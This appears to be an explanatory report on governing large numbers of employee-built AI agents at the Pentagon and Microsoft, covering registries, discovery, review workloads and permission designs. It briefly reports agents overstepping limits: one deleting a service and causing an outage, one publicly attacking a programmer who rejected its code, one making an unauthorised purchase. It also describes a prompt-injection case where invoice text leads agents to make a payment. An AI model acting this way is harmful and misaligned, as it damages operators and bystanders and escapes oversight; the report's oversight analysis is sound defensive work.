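# Overseeing large populations of AI agents built by non-programmers

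## What employee-built agents are and how many there are

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, chooses and carries out the steps of a task, such as reading files, looking up a record or sending email. Software firms now sell no-code builders, which turn a plain-language description and some menu choices into a working agent. Large employers have opened these tools to staff who have never written a program. The United States Department of Defense did so in March 2026, and its staff made more than 100,000 agents in about five weeks.

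Overseeing these agents means knowing which ones exist, what each can access and what it is doing, and being able to stop the ones that go wrong. The difficulty depends partly on how many there are, but more on what they can do, which depends on how people build them.

### From a description to a first action

Suppose a budget analyst on a military base spends an hour after every Tuesday call turning the notes into a list of who promised what. To have an agent do this, she opens the Pentagon's agent builder and types something like "read the notes from our Tuesday call and draft an email to the team saying who will do what, and by when". The task is typical. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the builder, lists action items from team calls among the things an agent could draft.

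The tool that builds the agent is itself a chatbot. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* describes how such a chatbot guides the person through working out what she wants, then codes the agent to match. It might ask which folder holds the notes, who should get the email, and whether the agent should send it or leave a draft. To reach the folder and the mail system, the agent needs connectors, which are ready-made links that let it read or change another system. The analyst picks these from a menu. The finished agent is usually closer to a set of saved settings than to a program: a name, standing instructions for the language model, a list of data sources and connectors, and a choice of who else may run it.

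The analyst is now the agent's maker. On Wednesday a colleague opens it and asks for this week's list. He is a user, and this single use of the agent is a session. The builder's software sends the language model the analyst's instructions, the colleague's request and a description of every operation the connectors offer. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names one of those operations, such as searching the folder for the newest notes. The model cannot open the folder itself, so the software reads the reply, runs the search through the connector and passes the notes back. That search is the agent's first action. The model then writes the summary and requests a second operation, which creates a draft email. This cycle of requests and results ends when the model returns an answer with no further request.

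The analyst saw almost none of this. She chose "mail" from a menu, but the connector's settings determine whether the agent can only draft messages or can also send and delete them. Her one-sentence description didn't mention those permissions or set the order of the steps. The model chooses the steps again in each session, so Thursday's run can follow different steps from Wednesday's even if the settings haven't changed.

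An agent should also have an owner, the person or team recorded as responsible for it once it is in use. The first owner is normally the maker. If the analyst moves to another base, her colleagues may keep using the agent while the record still lists her as its owner.

### From document search to unprompted action

The analyst's agent is a mild one. Milder still is an agent that only searches a set of documents and answers questions about them. It changes nothing, and the harm it can do is limited to wrong answers and to showing people passages they had no right to read. (That second harm can be serious, if the documents are personnel files.)

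An unnamed Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular agents on the department's platform draft After Action Reports, which record the lessons of an operation or exercise, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. A human is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. This safeguard depends on careful reading, but reviewers use the agents to save time, and they will probably read less carefully as the drafts improve and they get used to them.

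When an agent sends an email or updates an inventory record itself, its errors take effect before anyone reads them. The most autonomous agents run without a user starting them. A schedule or an event, such as an incoming message, starts them, and they act on several systems in turn, such as by reading an invoice, updating the ledger and notifying the supplier. Nobody is watching as they act, and a mistake in the first system carries over into the others.

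Breaking Defense described three mishaps that show what the more powerful kind of agent can do. At Amazon Web Services, an agent called Kiro purportedly chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again, which it could do without asking for permission, and a 13-hour outage followed. Another agent posted essays accusing a programmer of prejudice against AIs after he rejected its proposed change to the code of a public Python resource he administered. An agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". All three mishaps happened outside the Pentagon, and Breaking Defense does not say that any of the agents were made with a no-code builder, so they are weak evidence about the analyst's kind of agent. They are better evidence about access, because each agent could delete, publish or buy things, apparently without a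 person having to approve the step first.

A raw count is therefore a poor guide to risk. An organisation with 100,000 agents that search documents may face less risk than one with fifty agents connected to its payment system. The risk from an agent depends on which systems it can change, whose access it has, how many people use it, and whether a person sees the result before it takes effect. A count measures none of these. It also includes trials that their makers abandoned after an afternoon, and it depends on what the organisation chooses to call an agent. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the War Department promised staff "custom AI assistants" that perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and can be shared with a whole team for immediate use. Neither that notice nor Kelly names a system that the agents can change, so many of the Pentagon's agents may be little more than a saved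 instruction and a folder of documents.

### The Pentagon's GenAI.mil

The Department of Defense, since rebranded the Department of War, gives its staff commercial AI tools through a platform called GenAI.mil. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and on 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, a no-code tool for building agents. An unnamed official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April staff had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, had run more than 1.1 million sessions, and were averaging about 180,000 sessions a week.

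Dividing these figures gives about eleven sessions per agent since the launch, and fewer than two per agent per week. The spread around that average is wide, since one popular agent may account for thousands of sessions a week while another runs only once. Use may also have fallen from an early peak, because 1.1 million sessions in five weeks averages 220,000 a week, well above the 180,000 of mid-April. A burst of experimenting after the launch would explain the gap, but the two figures may also cover slightly different things. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated Defense One page sponsored by Google, reports that staff made over 40,000 agents in the first week, when the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had expected a handful. This fits the first explanation and leaves some 63,000 agents for the following weeks, or roughly 16,000 a week.

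Later counts are harder to reconcile. In May 2026 the War Department claimed "hundreds of thousands of agents in only five months", although only the platform was five months old and the agent builder was about two months old. On 26 June a notice from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO (2026)) repeated "hundreds of thousands" and gave 1.6 million users. A few days later Stanley, who heads that office, told a conference that the platform supported "more than 100,000" custom agents, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Both statements can be true, but an official would not normally say 100,000 if the platform had 300,000. He may have been repeating the April figure, or counting only agents still in use.

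The highest figure is the "more than half a million custom agents" on Defense One's sponsored page. It is plausible, because at 20,000 agents a week staff would have passed half a million about 25 weeks after the launch, in early September 2026. However, it comes from the company that supplies the builder. The number of people on the platform has certainly grown, reaching the September peak that Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Staff have also had a second way to build since 31 August. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* describes a military version of ChatGPT that includes custom GPTs, which are copies of the chatbot with a maker's own instructions and files. Whether future totals should include these depends on how "agent" is defined.

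All of these figures also count agents made or deployed, not agents still in use, and they come from a department that wants them to be large. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, also gave a figure of 100,000 agents, but he gave the period as "two weeks", while the other official had said five. He said staff are "pressurized to use it" and leaders are "cattle-driving" everything into the platform. Some of the agents were presumably built because supervisors pressed for them.

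The officials expressed confidence in the safeguards but gave few specifics. The agents have an Authorization to Operate, a formal decision that a system is secure enough to run, at Impact Level 5, which covers controlled unclassified information. The unnamed official told Breaking Defense that the authorization demonstrated "rigorous security controls" and was maintained through a framework of "clear operational boundaries". Robert Malpass, a deputy in the AI office, praised a test and evaluation team that had been working on how to judge the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI. He also said he was on "team 'Go Fast'", and his colleague Andrew Mapes argued that letting adversaries get ahead was the greater danger.

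This kind of authorization is good evidence about where the data is stored and who can log in, but much weaker evidence about the analyst's agent, which did not exist when officials approved the platform. In the remarks Breaking Defense published, nobody described a check on each new agent or said how many agents the department had suspended. The framework may well include such checks, and an official speaking to a reporter has reasons to leave out detail, but the public statements do not establish that anyone looks at an agent before a whole team starts using it.

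### What it would take to look at each one

The obvious safeguard is for a competent person to examine every agent before others can use it. TechRadar's *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* put the pace of building at more than 20,000 agents a week. Half an hour per agent is an assumption, roughly the time to read the instructions, check the connectors and the sharing, and try the thing once or twice. The number of reviewers is then

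$$\frac{20{,}000 \text{ agents} \times 0.5 \text{ hours}}{40 \text{ hours per reviewer}} = \frac{10{,}000}{40} = 250$$

all working full time, every week, on nothing else. That is a large staff for a department whose Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to a congressional audit covered in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

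The number of reviewers needed changes in proportion to the assumptions. If each reviewer spends only 30 hours a week reviewing, the department needs 333. Five-minute reviews would instead lower the original estimate to 42, but five minutes is hardly enough to read the instructions with care, let alone test anything. Reviewing the first week's 40,000 agents at half an hour each would have taken 500 reviewers; with fewer, some agents would have had to wait. The estimate also leaves out edits made after approval. A maker can add a connector the next day, and each such edit either goes unreviewed or puts the agent back in the queue.

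Approval before release also would not show what an agent does afterwards. Spending one minute reading the record of each session, at 180,000 sessions a week, would take another 3,000 hours a week, or 75 people working 40 hours each.

Much of this labour would be wasted. Agents averaged about eleven sessions each in the first five weeks, so a half-hour review would take nearly three minutes per session. Reviewing an agent that runs only once could easily take more time than the agent saves. It therefore makes sense to review agents selectively rather than abandon review. If one agent in fifty can change another system or serves many people, 400 of each week's 20,000 agents need a half-hour review, which five reviewers can manage. (The one in fifty is hypothetical; neither the Pentagon nor Google has published the real share.) Identifying those 400, whether by hand or automatically, requires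 a reliable list of all the agents and their connectors. Microsoft sorts its own agents in a similar way, letting employees freely share simple, low-risk ones and asking for documentation when a team's agent is more complex or has wider reach.

### Microsoft's counts and Gartner's forecast

Microsoft is the other organisation with a published population of this size. In late 2025 David Johnson, who works on governance in its IT department, said the company had more than 100,000 agents on its tenant, its own partition of the Microsoft cloud. In March 2026 VentureBeat reported that Microsoft had "visibility into more than 500,000 agents" in its corporate environment. The most used were for research, coding, sales intelligence, sorting customer requests and answering staff questions about HR.

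The Pentagon's experience suggests that a fivefold rise in a few months is possible, but the method of counting probably changed too. Over those months Microsoft was introducing Agent 365, a product for listing and controlling agents. *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (Paoli, 2026) describes it as handling agents from other vendors and agents running on people's own machines, as well as Microsoft's. Including these would raise the count even if no new agents had been built. VentureBeat did not report what Microsoft counted as an agent, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

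Microsoft has a commercial interest in the larger number, since it sells Agent 365 at $15 per user per month to companies worried about having too many agents. It has also been fairly candid about its progress, acknowledging as late as August 2026 that its way of running the product was unfinished. The manager of the internal rollout told Paoli that the hardest part had been getting the IT, security, identity and business teams to meet weekly and work from "the same picture".

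The research firm Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, according to Express Computer's *Gartner flags rising AI agent sprawl, outlines six-step governance framework*. That is a ten-thousandfold increase in three years, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit with Microsoft's. Microsoft is in the Fortune 500, and its 100,000 agents in late 2025 would alone bring the average across the 500 companies to 200. Either Gartner counted something narrower than Microsoft did, or its average is not a simple mean. The forecast is best read as a guess about direction, from a firm whose clients pay for help with the problem it describes.

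Even if the figure of 150,000 agents is accurate, reviewing them would take fewer people than the Pentagon needed, provided the agents were built at a steady pace. Over three years, that would be about 960 agents a week, which a dozen reviewers could handle at half an hour each. The Pentagon needed 250 reviewers because it opened its agent builder to three million people at once and urged them to use it.

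## Finding and listing every agent

Selective review depends on a registry, a central list of an organisation's agents that records each one's owner, permissions and status. A shadow agent is one that staff use but the organisation has neither approved nor listed. It may be harmless, but the people responsible for oversight can't review it or switch it off, because they don't know it exists.

Microsoft's IT department sets minimum requirements for such a list in *How Microsoft Does IT*, conference slides from April 2026 (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026). Administrators must be able to list every item that employees create. The list should include who created or changed each item, when, where, and what they changed. It must also be easy to consult, comprehensive and live.

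Suppose the budget analyst's agent, which should only draft emails, sends one to the wrong people. An investigator can use "who" to find someone to call, "when" to check whether a change came before the mistake, and "where" to identify the system that the person changed. "What" might show that someone had switched the mail connector from drafting to sending. Without "what", the investigator has only today's settings, which the same person may have quietly changed back.

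The standard applies to everything employees build. The slides also give a count of "500k+ Enabled M365 apps & agents", which combines apps with agents and is very close to the 500,000 agents VentureBeat had reported a month earlier. If both numbers come from the same tally, Microsoft has fewer than 500,000 agents.

### What an entry should contain

The table gives an invented entry for the analyst's agent. Most of its fields follow Microsoft's lists.

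| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A-20417 | Separates agents with the same name |
| Purpose | Drafts an action list from the Tuesday call | A baseline for judging later behaviour |
| Maker and owner | The analyst, for both | Someone to ask |
| Builder and place of use | Agent Designer; team chat | Which administrator can stop it |
| Data sources | One folder of notes, with its sensitivity label | How bad a leak would be |
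| Connectors | Mail: can create drafts, cannot send | What the agent can change |
| Whose access it uses | The user's | Which records it can reach |
| Who can run it | Nine colleagues | How far a mistake spreads |
| Status and last session | In use; last run on Wednesday | Separates live agents from abandoned trials |
| Last change | 14 April, by the analyst: added the folder | Reconstructing an error |
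| How found, last confirmed | Recorded by the builder; 20 April | How far to trust the entry |

The registry in Microsoft's Agent 365 covers much of this. Microsoft's *Exercise 1*, a training exercise for administrators, lists eleven fields on an agent's overview tab, including its publisher, platform, version, sensitivity and date of last update. Other tabs list its data sources, tools and permissions. Microsoft's minimum standard also requires information about who made the last change and what it was, which a version number and a date don't provide. Microsoft's audit tools may hold that information, but an investigator would then have to match two records.

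The most capable agents can also have the least informative entries. In an undated article that seems to predate Agent 365, Practical 365 explained that simple agents come with a standard-format description of their capabilities, which the admin centre can display. Agents with custom code lack one, so administrators had to open the tool used to build each agent to learn what it could do.

### How agents get onto the list

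The easiest way to fill a registry is to have the agent-building tool add an entry whenever someone makes an agent. This works even for makers who have never heard of a registry. According to Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry*, agents from Copilot Studio, one of the company's agent builders, register automatically. In April 2026, however, *Agent 365* (Mani and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) described the supported agents more narrowly as those "published to M365/Teams". That would leave out unpublished agents and those offered only through other channels, such as a public website.

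Microsoft's security product, Defender, fills part of this gap by finding all custom Copilot Studio agents, published or not. Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)* explains that the organisation must first have the right licences and opt into preview features. An administrator must then turn on one setting in Defender and work with a Power Platform administrator to turn on another in a separate portal. Defender doesn't collect the list unless both settings are on, and even then it can't find agents that staff build with another company's tools.

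Declaration covers some of those. The maker, or a developer acting for her, fills in a form or has the agent's software send its details to the registry. This can register an agent from anywhere, but only if someone knows about the rule and follows it. People who expect a refusal are the most likely to skip the form. According to Mani and Bandyopadhyay's slides, which draw on reports by Microsoft and Deloitte, 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work.

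Declarations also lapse. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) told customers on 1 May that the company was replacing the interface through which agents registered themselves, and that agents nobody registered again by 15 June would stop working. A deadline like this clears out abandoned agents, but it also switches off useful ones whose makers have left or missed the notice.

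In a third route, an administrator connects the registry to the organisation's accounts on other companies' platforms, such as Amazon's or Google's cloud, and the registry imports the agents it finds there. Microsoft offered this for Amazon and Google as a preview in May 2026. By November, Microsoft (2026) was describing connections to Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, with capabilities that vary by platform. This only works for accounts that somebody knows to connect. If a sales team pays for its own subscription with a departmental credit card, its agents will be missing from the registry. The Pentagon has a mild version of the same problem, since a full list would have to cover both Google's tool and ChatGPT.

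Some agents run on an employee's own computer, such as OpenClaw, an assistant that people install themselves, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Security software on the computer looks for them by checking for signs of known products. Microsoft's scan started with OpenClaw on Windows, with other widely used agents to follow, and it can also block the common ways OpenClaw runs. Because it looks for particular products, the scan can miss new or heavily modified agents. It can also miss anything on a device the organisation doesn't manage. Microsoft's IT department manages 701,000 devices, but those don't include the home computer where an employee might paste work documents into an agent.

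Administrators can also look for agents by the access they need. An outside agent normally needs an employee's approval before it can read her mail, and the company's directory records that approval. Searching those records for AI products can reveal agents that nobody declared. In Microsoft's own tenant, according to Powers and colleagues, employees can't approve such access themselves, and IT vets the apps that request it.

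This search misses agents that log in with a password or a stored key, and these may be common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the identity-software firm Strata, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static keys, and 43% passwords. The search also misses agents that operate a web browser by moving the cursor and typing, because the website may record only an ordinary visit by the employee. And an agent approved last year may no longer be running.

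Network traffic can also reveal agents, because most send each step of their reasoning to a language model on a provider's servers, and the addresses of those servers are known. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed security and intelligence specialists, who considered watching these addresses a workable way to find agents that run on local machines but use a remote model. However, ordinary software development now sends so much traffic to the same addresses that volume alone means little, and only unusual scale or timing stands out. This monitoring also misses agents whose model runs on the same computer, since they send no such traffic. It can miss agents in a vendor's cloud too, because their requests don't have to cross the customer's network.

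### What is unfinished in Agent 365

When Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365 in November 2025, it promised that IT leaders could track every agent "being used, built, or brought into the organization, eliminating blind spots". The following April, slides from Microsoft's IT department still listed "partial blind spots" under monitoring and audit. In May, the feature for discovering agents on staff computers was still in preview. The promise was a goal for the product, and customers who took it literally would have overestimated how complete their registry was.

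Part of the trouble was that Microsoft listed agents in two places, the Microsoft 365 admin centre and Entra, its identity system. According to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*, Agent 365 now holds the comprehensive inventory, while Entra lists only agents with their own Entra identity. Some older templates used to create these identities may be missing from the Agent 365 inventory until someone registers them.

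The admin centre has a map of agents for organisations with large numbers of them, but Microsoft supports the map's usage data only for organisations with fewer than 4,000 agents. Microsoft itself has at least 125 times that many apps and agents, and the Pentagon passed ten times the limit in its first week. Administrators can still filter or export the registry, but without usage data the map doesn't show which agents are busy and which are abandoned.

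Staff in Microsoft's IT department check the registry for accuracy and settle discrepancies with the teams that make each product, according to Paoli's article for Redmond Channel Partner. Paoli also lists lifecycle support, risk signals and automation as still evolving. The system seems to work well for agents that Microsoft itself supplies. Administrators analysed the sessions and locations of 58,000 users of one new agent, Cowork, in minutes. But an official, widely used product is the easiest kind of agent to find, so this is little evidence of how well the system handles obscure ones.

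By November 2026, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. Before the launch in May, a Microsoft executive told IT Brief New Zealand that "tens of millions" had appeared in the registry during a two-month preview. Makers could hardly have declared that many by hand in two months, so automatic capture probably added most of them. The total is good evidence that capture works at scale on supported platforms, but it doesn't show how many agents those organisations have elsewhere.

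### Estimating how many agents are missing

Comparing two lists of agents can give a rough idea of how many have not been found, which counting the known agents can't do. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and check how many are marked.

Suppose automatic capture finds 8,000 agents, a search of access approvals finds 5,000, and 4,000 appear on both lists. The first method therefore found 4,000 of the second method's 5,000, or 80%. If those 5,000 are typical of all the organisation's agents, the first method found about 80% of the total too, and its 8,000 agents imply

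$$\frac{8{,}000 \times 5{,}000}{4{,}000} = 10{,}000$$

agents altogether. The two lists contain 8,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 9,000 different agents, so about 1,000 are on neither.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the second list is typical. Both methods will easily find an official agent that a whole department uses and that connects to company mail, but they may miss one that an employee runs alone on files she copied by hand. When both methods tend to find the same agents, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

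Suppose the organisation has 16,000 agents, so automatic capture has found half of them. If the second list were typical, half of its 5,000 agents, or 2,500, would also be on the first, and the formula would correctly give 16,000. But because both methods are more likely to find official agents, the overlap is 4,000 and the formula gives 10,000. The organisation believes it is missing 1,000 agents when it is missing 7,000. Agents that neither method could find don't affect the calculation, however many there are.

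A standard margin of error won't reveal this, because it accounts for chance but not for how the two methods select agents. The lists are long, so the margin for these figures is only about 100 agents either way, which makes a badly wrong estimate look precise.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one list has "Tuesday notes" and the other has "Action items v2", an administrator may not realise they are the same agent. Missing 400 of the 4,000 matches would raise the estimate from 10,000 to about 11,100. Two methods that search mostly different places, such as a cloud platform and staff laptops, also find too few of the same agents, which makes the estimate too high. Timing also matters, because at the Pentagon's springtime pace, lists made a week apart would differ by some 20,000 new agents.

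It helps to estimate the number of each kind of agent separately, such as published and private ones, and add up the results. A better check is to pick employees at random and go through their tools with them. If 200 employees have 60 agents in total, and 45 of those are in the registry, the registry covers about 75% of agents. With so few agents, the true share could easily be anywhere from 64% to 86%, and the range is wider if a few enthusiasts made most of them. Employees may also hide agents they expect to lose. The check is still worth doing because it can find agents that no automatic method would.

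### What organisations say about their own lists

Surveys suggest that few organisations have a good inventory, though none of the published figures measures completeness directly. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Strata, 21% of organisations maintained a "real-time registry or inventory" of their agents. That figure could leave out an organisation that updates a thorough list every night and include one whose live list covers a single platform.

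The alliance's other survey, published in April 2026, has a more dramatic headline. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reported that the security firm Token Security commissioned the survey, which drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals. The article refers to respondents who "had discovered" unknown agents, which is slightly different from having agents that are still unknown. A company that never looks for unknown agents will report none, so the 82% partly measures how many companies are looking.

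Of the same respondents, 68% said they had strong visibility into their agents. Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have both claimed strong visibility and discovered agents they hadn't known about. Some may have gained their visibility by making those discoveries, and others were probably overconfident. Either way, an administrator's impression is a poor substitute for comparing lists. Strata and Token Security, which sponsored the surveys, both sell products for managing the identities and access of agents, so they benefit when customers worry about what they can't find.

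### Why outsiders can see almost none of them

Researchers, journalists and regulators would have very little to go on if they wanted to check these figures independently. Bollinger and colleagues, who studied how public information might reveal AI systems operating outside human control, found that the agents organisations run in their own cloud accounts are "almost entirely opaque" to outside observers. The model's provider logs the agent's requests and the organisation logs the actions that follow, but both sets of records are private. Some providers also let business customers turn off the logging of requests and answers, in which case even the provider may keep little.

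When an agent comes as part of another company's software, that company has the most complete records. The customer sees a filtered version of the records for its own agents, and the public sees none. Outsiders can still examine the company's general security, but they can't learn from that how many agents its customers have or what those agents can do.

Information about an organisation's agents usually becomes public because something has gone wrong. The organisation may leave a monitoring dashboard open to the internet, or an employee may accidentally publish an access key along with some code. Shadow agents are probably more likely than approved ones to leave such traces, since nobody has checked how their makers set them up. The traces are therefore a poor sample of the whole population.

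Public databases of AI incidents have a similar gap, because they depend on a person noticing that an agent caused the trouble and choosing to report it. Bollinger and colleagues found no arrangement that commits a government or company to investigate the reports. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what the organisations choose to publish to learn how large these agent populations are.

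## Whose permissions an agent uses

The registry entry for the budget analyst's agent lists its access as "the user's", so when a colleague runs the agent, it can open only the files that colleague can open. Other agents commonly use their maker's access, whoever runs them, or have an agent identity, an account that belongs to the agent and has its own permissions. A maker may choose between these options from a menu in seconds, but her choice affects which records the agent can reach, whose name appears in other systems' logs, and whether the agent still works after she leaves.

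### A payroll clerk shares her agent

Suppose a payroll clerk at a firm of 2,000 people builds an agent to answer the questions she keeps getting about pay dates and tax forms. She connects it to the payroll folder, which holds the pay calendar, the forms and the salary file. She chooses maker credentials, the setting that lets the agent open the folder with her access, and shares the agent with the whole firm.

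A warehouse supervisor opens the agent and types, "Am I paid about the same as the other supervisors?" The model requests a search of the folder for supervisors' pay, and the builder's software runs it through the connector, which still holds the clerk's sign-in from the day she set it up. The file system checks whether the clerk is allowed to read the salary file. She is, so it returns the matching rows, and the model writes an answer that includes the other supervisors' salaries.

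This happened without an attack or a malfunction. Microsoft warns in its Copilot Studio instructions that maker credentials can let a user retrieve information that only the maker's account may see. The file system allowed the request because it carried the clerk's name and nothing about the supervisor. Its log shows the clerk reading the salary file at 12:42, when she may have been at lunch, but the entry proves only that something used her access. The builder may keep a separate record of who ran the agent, but an investigator would have to match the two records by time, and thirty people might have been using the agent in that minute.

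The clerk could add "never reveal salaries" to the agent's instructions, which would probably prevent most such answers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that instructions can't be the only control, because a model doesn't always follow them. It recommends a separate check outside the model that can block the request itself.

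Makers can have innocent reasons for choosing this setting. Duffy (2026), posting on Microsoft's support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for handling IT requests, through his agent. He reasoned that his own read-only access was enough, and maker credentials let the agent use that access to answer colleagues. Read-only access stops an agent from changing records, but the payroll agent caused harm by reading them.

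When the clerk leaves the firm, IT normally closes her account, and the agent stops working for everyone, either at once or when its stored sign-in expires. An administrator under pressure to restore the agent may reopen the account. The agent then reads the salary file through an account that no current employee holds. If the clerk changes jobs within the firm instead, the agent's access changes with hers, even though nobody has edited the agent.

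### The same question with the supervisor's access

Suppose the clerk had chosen the user's access instead. The software has the supervisor sign in, or uses his open session, and searches the file system under his name. His account can't open the salary file, so the model has no salaries to report. His account probably can't open the pay calendar either, since that is in the same folder. The clerk has to move the calendar and the forms somewhere that everyone can read.

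The log now shows the right person, but it may not show that he used an agent. If it lists only his name, an investigator can't tell whether he opened a file himself or the agent opened it in a step he never saw. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raises this problem with agents that run under a person's account on his own computer. Such an agent can act without his full understanding or consent, and the log will still attribute the action to him.

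This version keeps working after the clerk leaves because it never used her account, but the agent no longer has an owner. If the supervisor leaves, only his own use of it ends.

Administrators can impose this arrangement in Copilot Studio, but Microsoft leaves both options available to makers by default. A Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio gave 25 August 2026 as the general release date for the block on maker credentials. Switching on the block affects every agent in the chosen part of the system at once. Scheduled agents fail because nobody is there to sign in, so an administrator with several hundred of them has a strong reason to leave the block off. Microsoft's roadmap also lists a narrower check, still in development, that would stop makers from sharing agents that depend on maker credentials (Microsoft, 2026). It would not affect private agents, which makes sense because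 maker credentials expose nothing new when the maker is the only user.

### The same question with an account for the agent

With an agent identity, the agent searches the file system under its own account. An administrator has allowed that account to read only the calendar and the forms, so the agent can't open the salary file, even if the finance director is asking. The agent can also run overnight with nobody signed in.

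This protection comes entirely from the narrow grant. If the administrator had taken the quicker route and granted access to the whole payroll folder, the supervisor would have received his colleagues' salaries, just as he did under maker credentials.

The log can show which agent opened a file, but not who asked it to, unless the request also carries the user's name. The agent also keeps working after its owner leaves. This suits a nightly job, but it means there is no failure to alert anyone that the owner is gone.

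### Delegated access tokens

Giving an agent the supervisor's password would let it do everything he can until he changes the password. A delegated access token gives narrower access. The organisation's identity system issues the token as a digitally signed message, and the agent attaches it to each request. The token can name the user, the agent, the system that should accept it, the permitted operations (its scope) and an expiry time. The payroll agent's token might let it read files on the supervisor's behalf for one hour.

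Microsoft's system uses three tokens for this, as its *Agent OAuth flows* describes. The supervisor signs in and receives the first token, which his software passes to the agent's blueprint, a template that one or more agents share. The blueprint then presents its own credential to get the second, an exchange token for this particular agent. The first two tokens are used to obtain a third, which gives access to the file system. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an automated summary of documentation changes, adds that these agents can't show the user a consent screen, so somebody must authorise their permissions in advance through the blueprint.

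Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or someone revokes it. A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for an access key that the firm replaces every 90 days. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer tokens can require the sender to prove that it also holds a secret key, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

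Neither a token's scope nor its expiry captures what the user wanted done. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the task requires, and "email.send" doesn't limit the recipients. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add that detail, but somebody has to supply it. A token can also outlast its task. The supervisor may have his answer in ten seconds, while the token remains valid for most of an hour.

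Which rules apply also depends on whether the token names the agent or a user. Microsoft's Conditional Access lets administrators set conditions on sign-ins, including those by agents. According to *Agent Id*, another page of the same change tracker, policies aimed at agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because the user is then the subject. A firm that used such a policy to bar certain agents from its payroll system would need a second policy to block them when they work with a user's token.

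### When one agent calls another

Suppose the payroll agent passes part of its work to a second agent that looks up dates. The second agent should receive only the access that the supervisor has, the payroll agent has and the task needs. If the supervisor may read the calendar, the forms and the warehouse rota, and an administrator has carelessly let the payroll agent read salaries, the rule gives

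$$\{\text{calendar, forms, rota}\} \cap \{\text{calendar, forms, salaries}\} \cap \{\text{calendar}\} = \{\text{calendar}\}$$

The agent can't access the salaries because the supervisor can't, and it can't access the forms because the task doesn't require them. Any further call can remove access but not add it. This applies the principle of least privilege, that a program should have no more access than its task requires, at every step.

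In practice the second agent often has its own account, with whatever access its maker once thought useful, and the supervisor's name isn't passed along with the request. Surapani and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, which the agent treats as an instruction and passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment system checks the finance agent's credential, finds it valid and pays.

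Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The payroll clerk's agent was already a confused deputy, even though that case involved only one agent and no malicious text. Passing the narrowed token along the chain would have prevented both failures, because neither the supervisor's rights nor a read-only task permits the final action.

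Even when each permission is narrow, an agent could combine the information it may read to infer something it has no permission to see. For example, an agent that may read pay bands, job titles and start dates could work out a colleague's approximate salary without opening the salary file. Surapani and colleagues found possible approaches, such as tracking where each piece of information came from, but no settled solution.

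### Why identical agents need separate identities

Suppose a firm's 200 departments each run a copy of the same expense-checking agent, and all 200 copies use one account. If one copy deletes a claim, the expense system's log records the account and the time. If twelve copies were active in that minute, an investigator can't tell from the log which of them deleted the claim. The copies' own records might show which one did, if the copies kept any and their clocks agree. Suspending the account would stop all 200 copies, including the 199 that had no part in the deletion.

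The shared account also hides unusual behaviour. A copy that starts reading a hundred times its normal number of claims adds only about 50% to the account's total, which could be mistaken for a busy month-end.

Microsoft gives each agent its own identity, so in ordinary use a log can distinguish the 200 expense checkers. But the credentials stay on the blueprint the agents share. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), an independent set of tests, confirmed that credentials couldn't be added to an individual agent. Anyone who obtains the blueprint's credential can act as any of the agents, so in a dispute the log proves only that someone with that credential used a particular agent's name.

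### Competing designs for limiting access

Surapani and colleagues compare several research designs that try to close the gap between a broad permission and a particular task.

| Design | How it limits an agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | Each holder of a token can add restrictions before passing it on | The receiving system understands the restrictions |
| Agent Identity Protocol | A chain of tokens records each step and narrows the access | Tool providers adopt the format |
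| PAuth | Software derives permissions from a plain-language task | The description is clear |
| AgenTRIM | A filter removes unneeded tools at each step | An accurate account of what each tool does |
| Progent | Rules on tools and their inputs apply to every call | Someone writes the right rules |
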